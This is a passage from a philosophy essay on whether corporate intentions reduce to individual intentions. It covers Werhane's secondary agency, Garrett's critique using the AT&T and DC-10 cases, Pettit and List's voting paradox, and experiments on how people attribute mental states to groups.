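Danley would look for the intention among the former team and the clerks. The team wanted to limit defaults but knew nothing about the flood or the baker. The clerk who handles her application intends to refuse it, but only because the rule requires him to, and he has no opinion about defaults.

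Ludwig would say that the shareholders refused the baker through the clerk. This explains why she can complain that the bank turned her down, and why replacing the clerk or selling the shares doesn't undo the refusal. But it doesn't identify anyone who meant to refuse her in order to limit defaults. A shareholder with a small part of her pension in the bank may not know that it lends to shopkeepers.

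Strudler would look for leaders who planned the refusals, and the current directors did not plan them. He might count the former team, who helped decide what the bank should do, and in that case he and Danley agree about them. They may disagree about the clerks. A clerk who only applies rules resembles Strudler's Volkswagen workers, but he is also an operator of the kind Danley had in mind. The pirate ship example does not settle this, because scrubbing the deck did not affect the ship's course, whereas the clerk's letter turns the baker down. The clerk is more like a slave at the oars, except that he took the job freely and knows what the letter will do.

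Small changes to the story make different people the intenders:

- A risk director sees that the rule now excludes sound businesses, but he keeps it because he would like the bank to leave the district. The intention to leave is a leader's, as Strudler would expect.
- One family owns the bank and tells its managers to get out of the district, and they use the address rule to do it. In this version the owners have the intention, as Ludwig's account would suggest.
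- The original team knew that shopkeepers in the district moved often and wrote the rule to keep them out without saying so. The designers had the intention, and Danley was right to look there.

The clerks could send the same letters in all three versions. Who intended the refusals depends on what people knew and wanted, so we can't infer it from their position in the bank.

### Whether the disagreement matters

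The reduction requires that some person or group be behind every corporate act, but not that it be the same kind of person each time. The critics also disagree partly because they have different aims. Danley asks where our concern should go, Ludwig asks what makes statements about corporate acts true, and Strudler asks who is responsible. A defender of the reduction can therefore borrow from all three and decide case by case who the real intenders are.

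That freedom is useful only if it is possible for all the candidates to fail. Otherwise the defender can move from the designers to the owners to the leaders until someone seems close enough. A reasonable test is that a person had the intention we ascribe to the bank only if she intended the bank to do that thing for that reason, and her intention helped bring it about. The risk director, the family and the scheming team all pass.

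The original story is harder to judge. The defender can point out that the team meant the bank to refuse any firm with a recent change of address, in order to limit defaults. That intention was real, had the right reason behind it, and led the bank to refuse the baker, so the reduction accounts fairly well for the bank's general policy. It accounts less well for the particular refusal. A shopkeeper might resolve in January to give strangers no credit, so as to avoid bad debts. When she turns a stranger away in June, she intends that refusal as a way of avoiding bad debts. She can do so because she is acting on her own resolution. At the bank, the people who made the resolution left long ago, and the clerk who acts on it doesn't share their reason.

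French would say that the team's reason and the clerk's act belong together because the rule is still in force at the bank. A critic can reply that this only means people still obey the rule. That may well be true, but it doesn't identify anyone who refused the baker in order to limit defaults. The critic would do better to say that nobody had that intention, which gives up the reduction in this case without conceding that the bank has a mind. The critics' disagreement is therefore a minor problem for the reduction compared with a case in which none of their candidates passes the test.

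### Donaldson's functional artifact

Thomas Donaldson, who had used the example of the hunting cat against French, later took a position between the two sides. In *Androids and Corporations* (2019), he objects to the idea that if corporations are not people, they must be like machines or stones and so have no rights or responsibilities. Even if every human being has a certain right, other things may have it too. But he also objects to treating the corporation as a black box to which we can attach any moral properties we like.

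Donaldson proposes that we first ask what kind of thing a corporation is. He answers that it is a functional artifact, something people make to do certain things. Snow shovels and locomotives are functional artifacts too, but a corporation makes decisions, so he thinks it has more in common with a decision-making AI system. Its moral properties should fit its purpose. A robot that directs traffic might have a limited right not to be hit by drivers, because it could not do its job otherwise, but that job would not give it a right to vote. By the same reasoning, a business firm needs the right to own property and make contracts but does not need religious freedom.

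Donaldson agrees with Danley that people make corporations and could make them differently. But he thinks corporations themselves have obligations, and that their makers are not free to choose all of those obligations. Any entity that makes decisions, including a robot, must respect people's basic rights. Beyond that, perhaps a ball-bearing maker may aim only at profit for its shareholders, but a drug company must also give weight to health. So even if the bank's former team cared only about defaults, that would not settle what the bank ought to do for the baker.

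This allows Donaldson to make demands of the bank without first finding out whether anyone intended to refuse the baker. It is less clear what follows when the bank fails to meet them. He says that if a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, we hold its designers responsible and not the car, although the car also makes decisions. He may mean that an artifact can be subject to a requirement without being to blame for breaking it. A lift ought to stop level with the floor, and if it doesn't, we blame the engineers. Danley could accept that much about companies. If Donaldson means that the bank itself can be at fault, he needs to show that it can recognize what it owes people like the baker and change its rules accordingly, which takes more than having a purpose.

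## Werhane's secondary actions

Patricia Werhane thinks a company can be at fault even though, strictly speaking, it never acts. Like Donaldson, she objected to French's claim that companies are moral persons, and she set out her alternative in *Persons, Rights, and Corporations* (1985). According to a summary in *Systems thinking and moral imagination* (2019), the book argues, partly to defend the rights of employees, that human beings have basic rights simply because they are human. Werhane was wary of treating companies as persons because persons have these rights, and she thought a large company with all of them would have too much power.

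### What a company does when people act for it

Werhane ascribes secondary actions to companies, and these depend on primary actions, which people perform. When a manager signs an office lease in the company's name, her signing is the primary action, and the company renting the office is the secondary one.

French could describe the case in much the same words, but he would say that the company acts as truly as the manager does, whereas Werhane thinks only the manager literally acts. For Ludwig, the manager acts for the shareholders. For Werhane, the manager acts for the company, a single collective that has goals and policies but no body or mind of its own.

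The philosopher David Copp had already used the phrase "secondary action" in the title of a paper on what groups do, *Collective actions and secondary actions* (1979). Botting (2011), in *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, defends Copp's later view that a group can in some ways be an agent in its own right. Botting calls this a weak form of autonomy, which we can accept without giving up our ordinary views about individual responsibility or the principle that what groups do should be explained in terms of individuals.

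Werhane treats corporate intentions the same way as corporate actions. She calls a company an intentional system, meaning something whose behaviour we can describe as intentional although it is not a person. Its "intentions" are outcomes of what people intentionally do. This is a weaker claim than the reduction, because many people's intentions can together produce something that none of them intended, as when drivers who each intend to drive home create a traffic jam.

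Keeley, the early critic of French, thought that even this granted companies too much. *Seeing the elephant*, a law-review survey of the debate, reports that he criticized Werhane together with John Ladd, a philosopher who compared formal organizations to machines. Keeley objected that both portray a company as an arrangement for reaching particular goals, and so credit it with intentions. He argued that we cannot tell which of a company's effects it intended without asking what the people in it intended. This is a fair challenge to anyone who infers a company's aims from its behaviour, but a weaker objection to Werhane, who already says that those aims come from people.

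### Half of the reduction

Werhane does not fit well into the usual division of the debate over corporate moral agency. *The moral status of the corporation, collective responsibility* (Cowton 2010) quotes the business ethicist Geoff Moore's remark that views on the matter are "essentially twofold and diametrically opposed". Werhane can easily be taken for a reductionist because, as Garrett notes, she describes herself as an "ontological individualist", someone who thinks that only individuals are ultimately real, and she calls corporations fictions. Yet David Rönnegard, in an article that Miyasaka translated into Japanese, lists her among the supporters of corporate moral agency and names only Ladd and Velasquez as exceptions.

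Werhane agrees with the reductionists that every corporate act depends on what people do. But she denies that corporate responsibility is always redistributable, that is, that we can always reassign all of it to individuals. She thinks a company may even be to blame when none of its people are. Velasquez doesn't need to ask whether corporate responsibility is redistributable, because he thinks companies are never morally responsible.

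Werhane calls companies secondary moral agents. In her view, a company can take moral considerations into account only if people in it do, though their doing so does not guarantee that the company will. For example, a firm where nobody cares about safety cannot respond to the danger of a machine. If an employee does care and reports the danger, the report may still sit in a tray for a year.

Werhane later applied the idea of secondary agency to the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, voluntary standards from 2011 which state that companies should respect human rights. If a company is only a collection of people, this responsibility falls on them and not on the company. If it is a full moral person, then in Werhane's view it acquires rights as well as duties, because anyone with a duty to respect human rights can claim the same rights in return. Her middle position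 is that a company, as a secondary agent, has real duties, along with rights that derive from those of individuals, never outrank them and concern only its economic business.

This explains why someone might want companies to be secondary moral agents, but it doesn't show that companies can be to blame when their people aren't. Phillips (1995), in *Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that corporate responsibility makes a practical difference only in cases where the company is responsible and no person is. Garrett observes that blaming only the company would give people angry about a disaster someone to blame, while letting those who sympathize with the managers go on calling them innocent. He and Werhane disagree about whether there are any such cases.

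### Discrimination at AT&T

Werhane's main example is the American telephone company AT&T, which kept women and members of minorities out of its better jobs until the early 1970s. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that deals with discrimination at work, presented the evidence in a 300-page report with 25,000 pages of supporting documents. AT&T advertised its low-paid jobs for operators and service representatives only under "Help Wanted – Women", and its recruiting brochures always referred to the people in those jobs as female. It steered men towards better-paid work that more often led to management. The company never admitted discriminating, but in response to a pending government suit it paid $15 million to 15,000 people who had "possibly" suffered, and agreed to an affirmative action programme.

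Werhane thinks a policy like this can take shape without anyone having much say in it. A proposal passes from committee to committee, and perhaps thousands of people handle it over the years, each inheriting earlier decisions and changing little. She concludes that an immoral corporate action could result from "a series of blameless primary actions".

That is a claim about what is possible, and AT&T is a poor illustration of it. Advertising badly paid work only in the women's column is discriminatory even if no other recruiter does it. If the recruiter was blameless, it must have been for some reason other than how little she contributed. Garrett suggests that Werhane is tempted to excuse the managers because they grew up in a society full of racism and sexism.

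But that excuse seems to cover the company too. AT&T got all its beliefs about women from people brought up in that society. If we could not have expected those people to see that the policy was wrong, it is hard to say why we should have expected AT&T to see it.

Garrett does not accept the excuse even for the managers. He agrees that, given the times, it may be less fitting for outsiders who shared their advantages to condemn them loudly, but he thinks the managers were still responsible. A manager who inherits an unjust practice may still be at fault for refusing to challenge it, and her refusal gets harder to excuse as the injustice becomes more obvious. The civil rights movement had been active since the 1950s, so a manager in 1970 had much less excuse than one in 1940. The later manager was probably also better off than her predecessors and could less easily claim that she had to put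 her own survival first.

This seems right about managers who had some influence over hiring. It is less convincing about a junior recruiter whose protest would have changed nothing. Perhaps she should have protested anyway, but then we are blaming her for keeping quiet. We would need a further argument to show that the silence of many such people amounts to responsibility for keeping women out of management.

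### The door of Ship 29

French's example of a plane crash comes closer to what Werhane needs. On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door shortly after leaving Paris for London. The cabin floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. McDonnell Douglas, the plane's manufacturer, knew the door was dangerous and had issued instructions for modifying it. In the company's records, all the required work on this plane (Ship 29 at the factory) was marked as done, but according to the reference article *DC-10 Case*, workers had left out a critical item.

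Three inspectors' stamps on the work records certified the modification. French blamed the crash less on these inspectors than on lax inspection procedures, which he said were long-established practice at the company. He did not try to divide the blame for the procedures. In his view, the responsibility we can fairly assign to individuals for producing the plane does not "add up to" the responsibility for its crash.

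French returned to Hamlet to explain how the company could be to blame for something it never meant to happen. Hamlet stabbed through the curtain without checking who was there, so he was willing to have an innocent person die. French thought that people and companies must answer for what they are willing to have happen. Garrett doubts that the comparison helps. It is hard enough to establish what a person was willing to let happen, and Hamlet may have acted out of anger or hatred, which rarely motivate an aircraft manufacturer.

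The idea that the blame adds up is also unclear. If two people push a third off a bridge, each may be responsible for the death, not for half of it. It would be clearer to claim that the company was to blame for some feature of the crash that no person was to blame for.

Garrett checks whether that was so. Two of the three inspectors denied stamping the records for the door, and one of them said that his stamp had never left his possession. The victims' lawyers could not find out whether someone had forged the marks, because the company's lawyers objected to their questions and the case settled before trial. So either the inspectors were lying and bear much of the blame, or their superiors approved the plane for flight without checking that the work had been done.

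McDonnell Douglas had built several DC-10s for Japanese customers, who bought from its rival Lockheed instead after Lockheed paid bribes. Turkish Airlines agreed to buy the planes but insisted on having them in service within twelve weeks, in time to carry Turkish migrant workers home from Europe for Christmas. Introducing a wide-bodied jet normally took about two years. Someone agreed to those terms, and Garrett thinks a failure to check the door would be understandable under that kind of pressure, though not excusable.

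Other evidence also points to decisions people made. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported that the American aviation regulator had agreed, at the company's request, to deal with the door through a service bulletin rather than a binding directive. The regulator's former head maintained that a bulletin was just as effective, but several planes still lacked the modification eight months later. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* describes a memo from Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which worked on the plane. He warned his superiors that he expected planes to be lost if the design did not change. They decided that it was not their job to tell McDonnell Douglas, which they assumed already knew.

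Convair's managers were relying on the same excuse as the employees in the variant of the Gulf case, who all reasonably left the warning to someone else. The excuse sounds much worse coming from the managers, because they had been told to expect crashes and could have asked McDonnell Douglas what it knew.

French could still point to the factory as a whole. Garrett quotes *Destination Disaster*, a book by three journalists, which describes a plant where everybody was responsible for something in particular and nobody would accept general responsibility for anything. He takes this as evidence against the managers, who ought to have known that a safe product depends on sound inspections. People set up the lax procedures and taught them to their successors.

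### Whether a practice can be to blame

Werhane commented on an early version of Garrett's paper at a philosophy meeting in 1988 and replied in print in *Corporate and individual moral responsibility* (1989). In the 1988 comments, which Garrett quotes, she says that moral responsibility belongs both to the people who create and carry out a company's policies and to "the policies and practices themselves". This helps explain how a company that, on her view, cannot literally act could be responsible for anything. She can say that the responsibility attaches to policies and practices that shaped what people did.

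Garrett answers that we don't treat human beings this way. If a man cheats his customers because he is greedy, we blame the man, not his greed. His greed explains the form his conduct took, much as a company's policies explain its conduct. The analogy is strongest against French, who held that companies were persons in the same sense as people. Werhane never said that, so she can reply that companies need not resemble people in this respect. She would still have to explain what blaming a policy involves, since a policy cannot feel guilty or change its ways.

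Werhane's explanation is partly practical. She says that unless we hold the policies liable too, they will continue after we have punished the individuals. That may well be true, and it is an excellent reason to change the policies. Similarly, if careful drivers keep crashing at a badly laid-out junction, we should rebuild it, but nobody would say that the junction had done wrong.

Werhane also argues that when we created companies, we created something new to hold responsible by convention, without reducing the responsibility of individuals. We do have such conventions, such as holding a chief executive responsible for what her subordinates do. But Garrett points out that this is fair only if she had the power to prevent what they did. Otherwise, we are making her a scapegoat. He thinks the same applies to the company. If no superior was responsible for preventing an employee's act, he cannot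 see how we could have expected the company to prevent it.

### Tracing the authors

Werhane also holds policies responsible because the nature of collective action means we cannot always trace them to the people who developed them. Garrett suspects her of confusing our inability to find out who shaped a policy with there being no one who did. The minutes may have disappeared or the managers may have died, which makes it difficult to blame the right people. Courts have limited time and powers of investigation, but a philosopher who asks who was responsible should ignore such limits and consider what an all-knowing observer would see.

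Werhane had rejected arguments based merely on practical difficulty, yet her later examples often seem to depend on them. After the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven workers, she wrote that thousands of people at BP and its contractors had helped to build the rig and make it safe. We hold BP legally responsible, she said, because we cannot track them all down. That is a sensible reason for corporate liability, but it does not support the idea that some of the blame belonged to nobody.

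The all-knowing observer might still find many authors who each did very little. Werhane's argument depends on this possibility, which the difficulty of tracing people neither supports nor rules out.

### Combined weakness of will

Garrett also tries to explain why Werhane's view is attractive. He agrees that the managers in these cases were mostly no worse than average, and that what their companies did was terrible. He explains this by akrasia, Aristotle's term for acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do, often translated as "weakness of will". Aristotle was thinking mainly of people who cannot resist physical pleasures, but Garrett's managers give in to a desire for status, security and the good opinion of their colleagues.

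Garrett thinks this weakness is harder to notice than the ordinary kind and lasts longer. Because the managers share it, nobody at the meeting objects, and over time they work out reasons that ease their consciences. They may treat their families well and set themselves limits, such as cutting corners only in a crisis or only within the law. A manager who puts the schedule ahead of a safety check may even win a promotion, whereas a glutton soon suffers physically from overeating.

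An organization then combines many such lapses and adds powerful technology. A director says that the company must break even on a project whatever happens, which, taken literally, permits any means. He need not know which check a subordinate will skip as a result. The harm may be so great that, without an organization, only a wicked person could have caused it. Garrett thinks this is why the individual faults, taken together, seem too small for the harm, since we look for wickedness on the same scale and find people who lacked the courage to object.

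This is a plausible account of the DC-10 sale, but Garrett has little direct evidence of what the managers were thinking. He supposes that some managers at AT&T "undoubtedly" saw the injustice and kept quiet to protect their positions. That may be true, but others sincerely shared the company's stereotypes. A man who sees nothing wrong in keeping women out of management is not acting against his own judgement when he does it. He may be to blame for his prejudice, but weakness of will does not explain what he did.

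### Can blameless people make a blameworthy company?

Garrett says his strategy is to show that every attempt to establish unredistributable responsibility is "not proven", and he succeeds with both examples, because each involves people who should have acted differently. But he also calls the doctrine false. That claim needs a general argument, which he offers at the end of his paper. He says that if corporate actions are only individual actions under another description, then a company cannot know more than its people know "taken collectively", and could not have done more than they could. So it cannot incur any blame that is not also theirs.

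The word "collectively" in Garrett's premise allows the sort of case that he wants to exclude. One engineer might know that a cargo door can come open in flight, another that the cabin floor will collapse if it does, and a third that the control cables run beneath the floor. Collectively, they would know that a faulty door can bring down the plane, though none of them would know it individually. If the company's knowledge is the sum of theirs, the company would know enough to be at fault even though no engineer would.

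He could answer that someone should have brought the engineers together. That is probably true in most real companies, which is why examples like Werhane's so often involve a negligent manager. To rule this out, we have to suppose that the managers took every reasonable precaution and that the three reports never met because of a coincidence nobody could have foreseen. But then it no longer seems obvious that the company did anything wrong, because what happened looks like an accident.

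Werhane might say that we can fairly expect more of an aircraft manufacturer than of any of its employees, because it can appoint someone to compare the reports. But on her own account, it can do that only if some person sees the need and acts. If nobody was at fault for failing to see the need, it is hard to identify anything else the company failed to do. Accepting one half of the reduction therefore makes it difficult for her to reject the other, at least where blame is concerned. She could say that the engineers and managers together should have prevented the crash, although none of them was individually at fault. Someone like Strudler could accept that and still deny that McDonnell Douglas, as distinct from this group of people, was to blame.

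Garrett blames people for haste, silence and ignoring their consciences, but none of these is an intention to do what the company did. At AT&T some managers did intend women to fill the low-paid jobs, so someone who reduces corporate intentions to individual ones can point to them. At McDonnell Douglas the managers intended to deliver the planes by Christmas, but probably none of them intended to send one up with an unmodified door. We can hold them responsible for the crash without supposing that they did.

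## Decisions that nobody in the organization intended

The DC-10 crash is a poor test of the reduction, because McDonnell Douglas didn't intend the crash either, on any account of corporate intention. A better test would be a decision that an organization makes, for reasons it can state, when nobody inside it has that intention. French thought that company policy made such decisions possible, and later philosophers described a voting procedure that seems to produce them.

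### French on policies and directors

In his 1979 paper, French answered an objection he expected by arguing that a company's policies need not reflect only its directors' current goals, and that in most large companies they don't. He granted that founders usually set up a company to serve their own interests or shared goals. But he thought that even in a young company these interests blend into a long-range point of view that differs from the founders' individual purposes. He added that basic policies are more stable than people's purposes, that amendments usually concern minor matters, and that a radical change of policy creates a new corporation.

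The point about stability counts against someone who looks only at the present directors' goals. The directors of the bank that refused the baker had never discussed the address rule, so it can't have reflected their goals. But it did reflect the goals of the team that wrote it, and a defender of the reduction can appeal to those instead. French's remark about radical change doesn't help his argument either. If a company that changes its basic policies becomes a different company, then every company has stable basic policies by definition, and their stability isn't evidence of whose policies they are.

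The blending of interests is more promising. Suppose one founder of a bakery wants to make the best bread in town and the other wants to get rich. They settle on selling decent bread at moderate prices and opening a new shop every year. Neither wanted this at the start, but both know what they agreed to, and both now intend the bakery to do it. So a compromise can differ from what anyone originally wanted and still be what everyone intends.

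French suspected that the objection came from a prejudice in favour of human beings. He thought his critics regarded corporate intent as illegitimate because it grew out of human psychology, when the question was whether we can correctly describe the company as having acted for a reason. He is right that the origin of an intention doesn't settle whose it is. A woman's ambition may come from her parents and still be hers. But she has it whatever her parents now want, and to show the same of a company, French needs a case in which it has an intention that its people don't share even while they are making the decision.

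### A vote against every voter

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a case of this kind. The employees of a company that they own themselves must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three employees hold these views:

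| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A thinks the protection wouldn't work, B thinks there is little to protect against, and C thinks they can't afford it, so each has a good reason to keep the pay rise. If they vote on the pay rise itself, which Pettit calls the conclusion-centred procedure, they keep it by three votes to none. Under the premise-centred procedure, a chairperson takes a vote on each of the three conditions, and the group does whatever the results imply. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the group gives up the pay rise even though every member wants to keep it.

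This can happen because a different majority accepts each condition, and no employee belongs to all three majorities. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already identified the problem in courts with several judges. In one of Pettit's examples, a defendant is liable only if his negligence caused an injury and he had a duty of care towards the victim. One judge accepts only that the negligence caused the injury, another accepts only that the defendant had a duty of care, and the third accepts both. A majority finds for the victim on each point, but two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

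One might wonder why a sensible group would ever decide in the premise-centred way. Pettit answers that any group with a purpose builds up a record of decisions, and that its earlier decisions become premises for later ones whether or not anyone planned it. He imagines a political party with three members:

- In March, A and B outvote C, and the party promises not to raise taxes.
- In June, A and C outvote B, and the party promises to spend more on defence.
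- In September, the party has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. B and C are in favour. A is against, because A wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending.

Each member has a consistent budget in mind. But if the party follows the majority again in September, it will have promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes, which would require borrowing. Pettit thinks a party that did this regularly would become a laughing stock, and that nobody could take seriously its claim to have a purpose. It can go back on an earlier promise now and then, but not every time. So it will often have to let its past decisions settle the new question, even when most members prefer a different answer.

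A cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the difficulty. In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List published a proof that no procedure can meet certain conditions, each of which looks reasonable. The procedure must work whatever consistent views the members hold. It must count all members equally. It must settle each question by looking only at the members' answers to that question, and do so in the same way for every question. Finally, it must give the group a complete and consistent set of answers. The court case shows why these conditions conflict:

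1. Exactly two of the three judges accept each of the following statements: the defendant's negligence caused the injury, he had a duty of care, and he is not liable.
2. A procedure that counts judges equally and treats every statement alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three.
3. If it accepts them, the court contradicts the law, which makes the defendant liable when the other two conditions hold.
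4. If it rejects them, the court must say that his negligence did not cause the injury and that he had no duty of care, but that he is liable all the same. That contradicts the law too.

Groups that want consistent views usually give up the condition that each question be settled by the members' answers to that question. The employees' three votes against giving up the pay rise then make no difference to the group's decision on it.

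List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on one question depends on its members' attitudes on all the questions taken together, not just on that one. In a second workplace, everyone might agree that the protection would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but nobody thinks the danger is serious. As in the first workplace, all three employees want to keep the pay rise, but here the premise-centred procedure lets them keep it. The employees' views about the pay rise are the same in both workplaces and the decisions are opposite, so those views don't by themselves determine the group's decision. But if two workplaces used the same procedure and their members held the same views on every question, the groups would reach the same decisions. The result depends only on the procedure and the members' views, which rules out anything like the "ghostly organizational spirit" that Velasquez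 warned against.

### From a verdict to an intention

The vote shows that a group's official verdict can differ from the judgement of every member. It does not by itself show that the group judges or intends anything. The British philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that statements about a group's judgements and intentions were always indirect statements about its members. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions means that all or most workers are determined to resist it. The employees' decision is a clear counterexample to this account of what we mean, because the group decided to give up the pay rise although none of the employees wanted to.

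Velasquez would be less troubled. He already allowed that a committee could give a company beliefs that nobody on the committee held, as a child gives beliefs to a toy soldier. To answer him, Pettit, who thinks the difference is rational unity, needs to show that the employees' group is more like a person than a toy soldier is. Something has real attitudes only if it revises them for good reasons and acts on them. It tends to drop a belief when it learns that the belief is false, and to take a step when it believes that the step will bring about something it wants.

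A group of people who share an intention in Bratman's sense may fail this test. They may all know and accept that the group counts as intending whatever most of them vote for on the day, and then vote for contradictory things in March and September. According to Pettit, a group becomes an agent by holding itself to its own earlier judgements. On this view, the same discipline that can lead a group to a decision that every member opposes also qualifies the group as having a mind.

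In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit illustrates this idea of an agent with a small robot on a table with bottles. When a bottle is on its side, the robot rolls to it and sets it upright. When all the bottles are standing, it does nothing. Pettit says that the robot represents its surroundings and has a purpose, because it reliably does what would achieve that purpose if its representations were correct. Velasquez's toy robot, which keeps walking when there is an obstacle ahead, doesn't adjust to anything. Companies adjust through changes in what their members think and do, while the bottle robot uses circuits, but Pettit thinks this difference doesn't affect whether companies are agents.

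The philosopher Kendy Hess also defends an account of corporate agents that does not require consciousness. *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper that criticizes such views, groups her with List, Pettit and others who explain mental states by what those states do. In the paper's summary of this approach, a company's desires are whatever sets its aims and its beliefs are whatever guides it in reaching them, provided that its internal structure organizes the two so that it can act. Pettit cites Hess for the point that this structure may work through many smaller structures spread across the company, so the company's beliefs need not come from a single vote.

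Suppose a supermarket chain sets its bread orders, staff rotas and delivery times from the previous month's figures, with different people in charge of each. Its customers gradually move their main shopping from Saturday to Thursday, and the orders, rotas and deliveries change to match. The chain now acts as it would if it believed that Thursday was its busiest day, although each employee has seen only her own figures and nobody has put them together. If a belief is whatever guides behaviour in this way, the chain believes that Thursday is its busiest day, even though no employee does.

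Danley's chess computer passes the same test, but Pettit accepts even the bottle robot as an agent. So the two sides agree about what companies and chess computers can do, but disagree about whether intending something requires a conscious mind, as Velasquez thinks it does. Hess (2018), in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, argues that a company can even have moral obligations of the kind Kant described without being conscious, because it can act on principles that everyone could adopt and can treat people as more than means to its ends.

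*Zombies Incorporated* takes the opposite side, comparing companies to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave as we do but have no experiences. Its premise is that we owe an important kind of moral concern to any "standard agent", anything with the same kind of psychology as a human being. We don't owe companies that kind of concern, so they aren't standard agents. The paper suggests that this is because they have no experiences and only mimic agency.

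Most people would agree that closing down a company is not like killing someone. But Pettit could accept the conclusion about standard agents, since he says that a group is an unusual kind of agent, with no perception or memory of its own and with judgements only on the narrow range of matters that concern its purpose. To show that companies have no intentions at all, one would have to show that intending requires experience, and the fact that we owe companies less concern doesn't establish that. Even if companies only mimicked intention, that wouldn't help the reduction, because A, B and C would still not have intended to give up their pay rise.

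Pettit also considers whether a system can have attitudes of its own if someone controls it remotely or has rigged its responses in advance. He answers that a group forms its judgements internally. This seems right for the employees, because whoever set up their voting procedure did not build in any answer about electrocution. It is less clear for the bank, whose former team had decided in advance what to do with every firm that had recently moved.

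### Replies on behalf of the reduction

A defender of the reduction can point out that A, B and C all meant to follow the procedure. They took part knowing that it might go against them, so perhaps they intended whatever came out of it, including the loss of the pay rise. They may well have had such a blanket intention. But they would have had the same intention if B and C had both thought the danger trivial and the group had kept the pay rise. Since the intention fits both results equally well, it can't be the intention to bring about one of them.

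Ludwig could say that the three employees made the decision together, as two people carry a sofa upstairs together. But the two people both intend to get the sofa upstairs, whereas each employee opposes the result their votes produce.

A defender might instead attribute the intention to the person who chose the procedure. This sometimes works. A manager who has talked to all three employees, and knows that they would refuse to give up the pay rise, might propose voting on the conditions one at a time so that the safety equipment gets bought. She intends the purchase as protection against electrocution, and her intention helps to bring it about, so she passes the same test as the risk director at the bank. But suppose that the founders adopted the procedure years earlier so that the company could give consistent reasons for what it did. They had no view about electrocution. They had even less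 of a view about this decision than the bank's former team had about the baker, because that team had at least written a rule about firms like hers.

The most convincing reply is that A, B and C can still change the result after the vote. When the chairperson reads it out, they all see that they are about to give up money they would rather keep. They can vote again, or decide that the danger isn't serious after all, which Pettit allows a group to do from time to time. If they let the result stand, surely they are the ones who have decided.

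I think this is right about who controls the decision, and that is a good reason to hold all three responsible for it. When A signs the order for the equipment, she also intends the company to buy it. But she doesn't intend the purchase to prevent electrocution, because she thinks the equipment won't work. She signs because the group has voted and she thinks it should stick to its procedure. C comes closer to the group's reason, since he believes there is a serious danger and the equipment would reduce it. But he doesn't think this is worth the money, and he wouldn't have bought the equipment without the vote. So the review does mean that some people intend the purchase, but their reason for it is different from the group's.

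There may also be no review. In a larger company, the safety department might decide whether a danger is serious, the engineers whether a remedy works, and the finance department whether the company can afford it. A purchasing clerk then orders anything that all three have approved. The head of safety may privately think the remedy useless, while the heads of engineering and finance both think the danger trivial. All three would reject the purchase if asked, but each has truthfully answered the only question put to their department. The clerk sees that all three have signed the form and has no opinion about the danger or the remedy.

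Another reply is that people don't vote as honestly as the example assumes. A knows that the group will buy the equipment if all three conditions pass. If she votes that the danger isn't serious, though she believes it is, that condition fails two to one and everyone keeps the pay rise. B or C could do the same with one of the conditions they accept. To explain the result, we would then have to know what A wanted and what she expected the others to do, not just the group's reasons.

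This is a strong objection to explaining what groups do without looking at their members, but it gives less support to the reduction. If A lies, the group's decision about the pay rise matches what everyone wants, but the group now officially holds that the danger isn't serious, which only B believes. The group still differs from its members, now on a premise instead of the conclusion.

None of these replies identifies a person who intended the purchase for the group's reasons, except where someone rigged the procedure. The vote is therefore a much stronger objection to the reduction than to Velasquez's view that companies have only as-if intentions.

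### What people mean when they talk about groups

French said he was using "intend" in its ordinary sense, so how people ordinarily talk matters to some extent. Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014), in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, tested whether people ever ascribe a mental state to a group while denying it to the members. They gave eight short stories to 116 Yale students and faculty, two of whom did not finish. After each story, some participants rated whether the group had the mental state, some whether any member had it, and others whether each member had it, on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes").

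In four of the stories, all the members of a group share an attitude that the group itself need not have. For example, the members of an organization that opposes the death penalty also like American history, so the same people form a separate historical society. Participants were much more willing to say that the society's members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the society did.

In the other four stories, the group has something that its members lack. In one, an organization builds a space shuttle, but no single person works on every part. In another, some members of a community association want punk at an event and can't stand classical music, others want classical and dislike punk, and the association settles on classic rock. For these four stories, participants agreed more with statements about the group than with statements about any or each of its members, and their average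 answer about the group was clearly above the midpoint of the scale. The type of question accounted for about 62 per cent of the variation in their answers, compared with about 42 per cent for the other stories.

This is good evidence against Quinton's view that people always use a group's name as shorthand for its members. They do sometimes, though. Jenkins and colleagues mention earlier research in which people agreed that a fraternity "got drunk" if each member got drunk in his role as a member.

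But the shuttle story is about knowledge and the music story is about preference, so neither is much evidence about intention. The music story resembles the bakery, because by the end of the meeting every member may intend the association to play classic rock, even though it is nobody's favourite. Participants who said that the association "preferred" classic rock may also have meant only that the association had chosen it.

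In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of nineteen people while they read 180 short statements. Some described what a person thought, for example that George Hailwood was sure that rutabaga production was falling. Some said the same of a company, United Food Corp., and others reported the facts without mentioning anybody's thoughts. The researchers focused on three areas that are usually active when people think about other people's minds: the right temporo-parietal junction, the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. All three were more active for statements about the person's or the company's thoughts than for the plain facts, and none differed significantly between the person and the company.

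The participants also predicted behaviour, such as whether Hailwood or the company would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the problem. These questions contained no words for mental states, and the researchers again found no significant difference. But with so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

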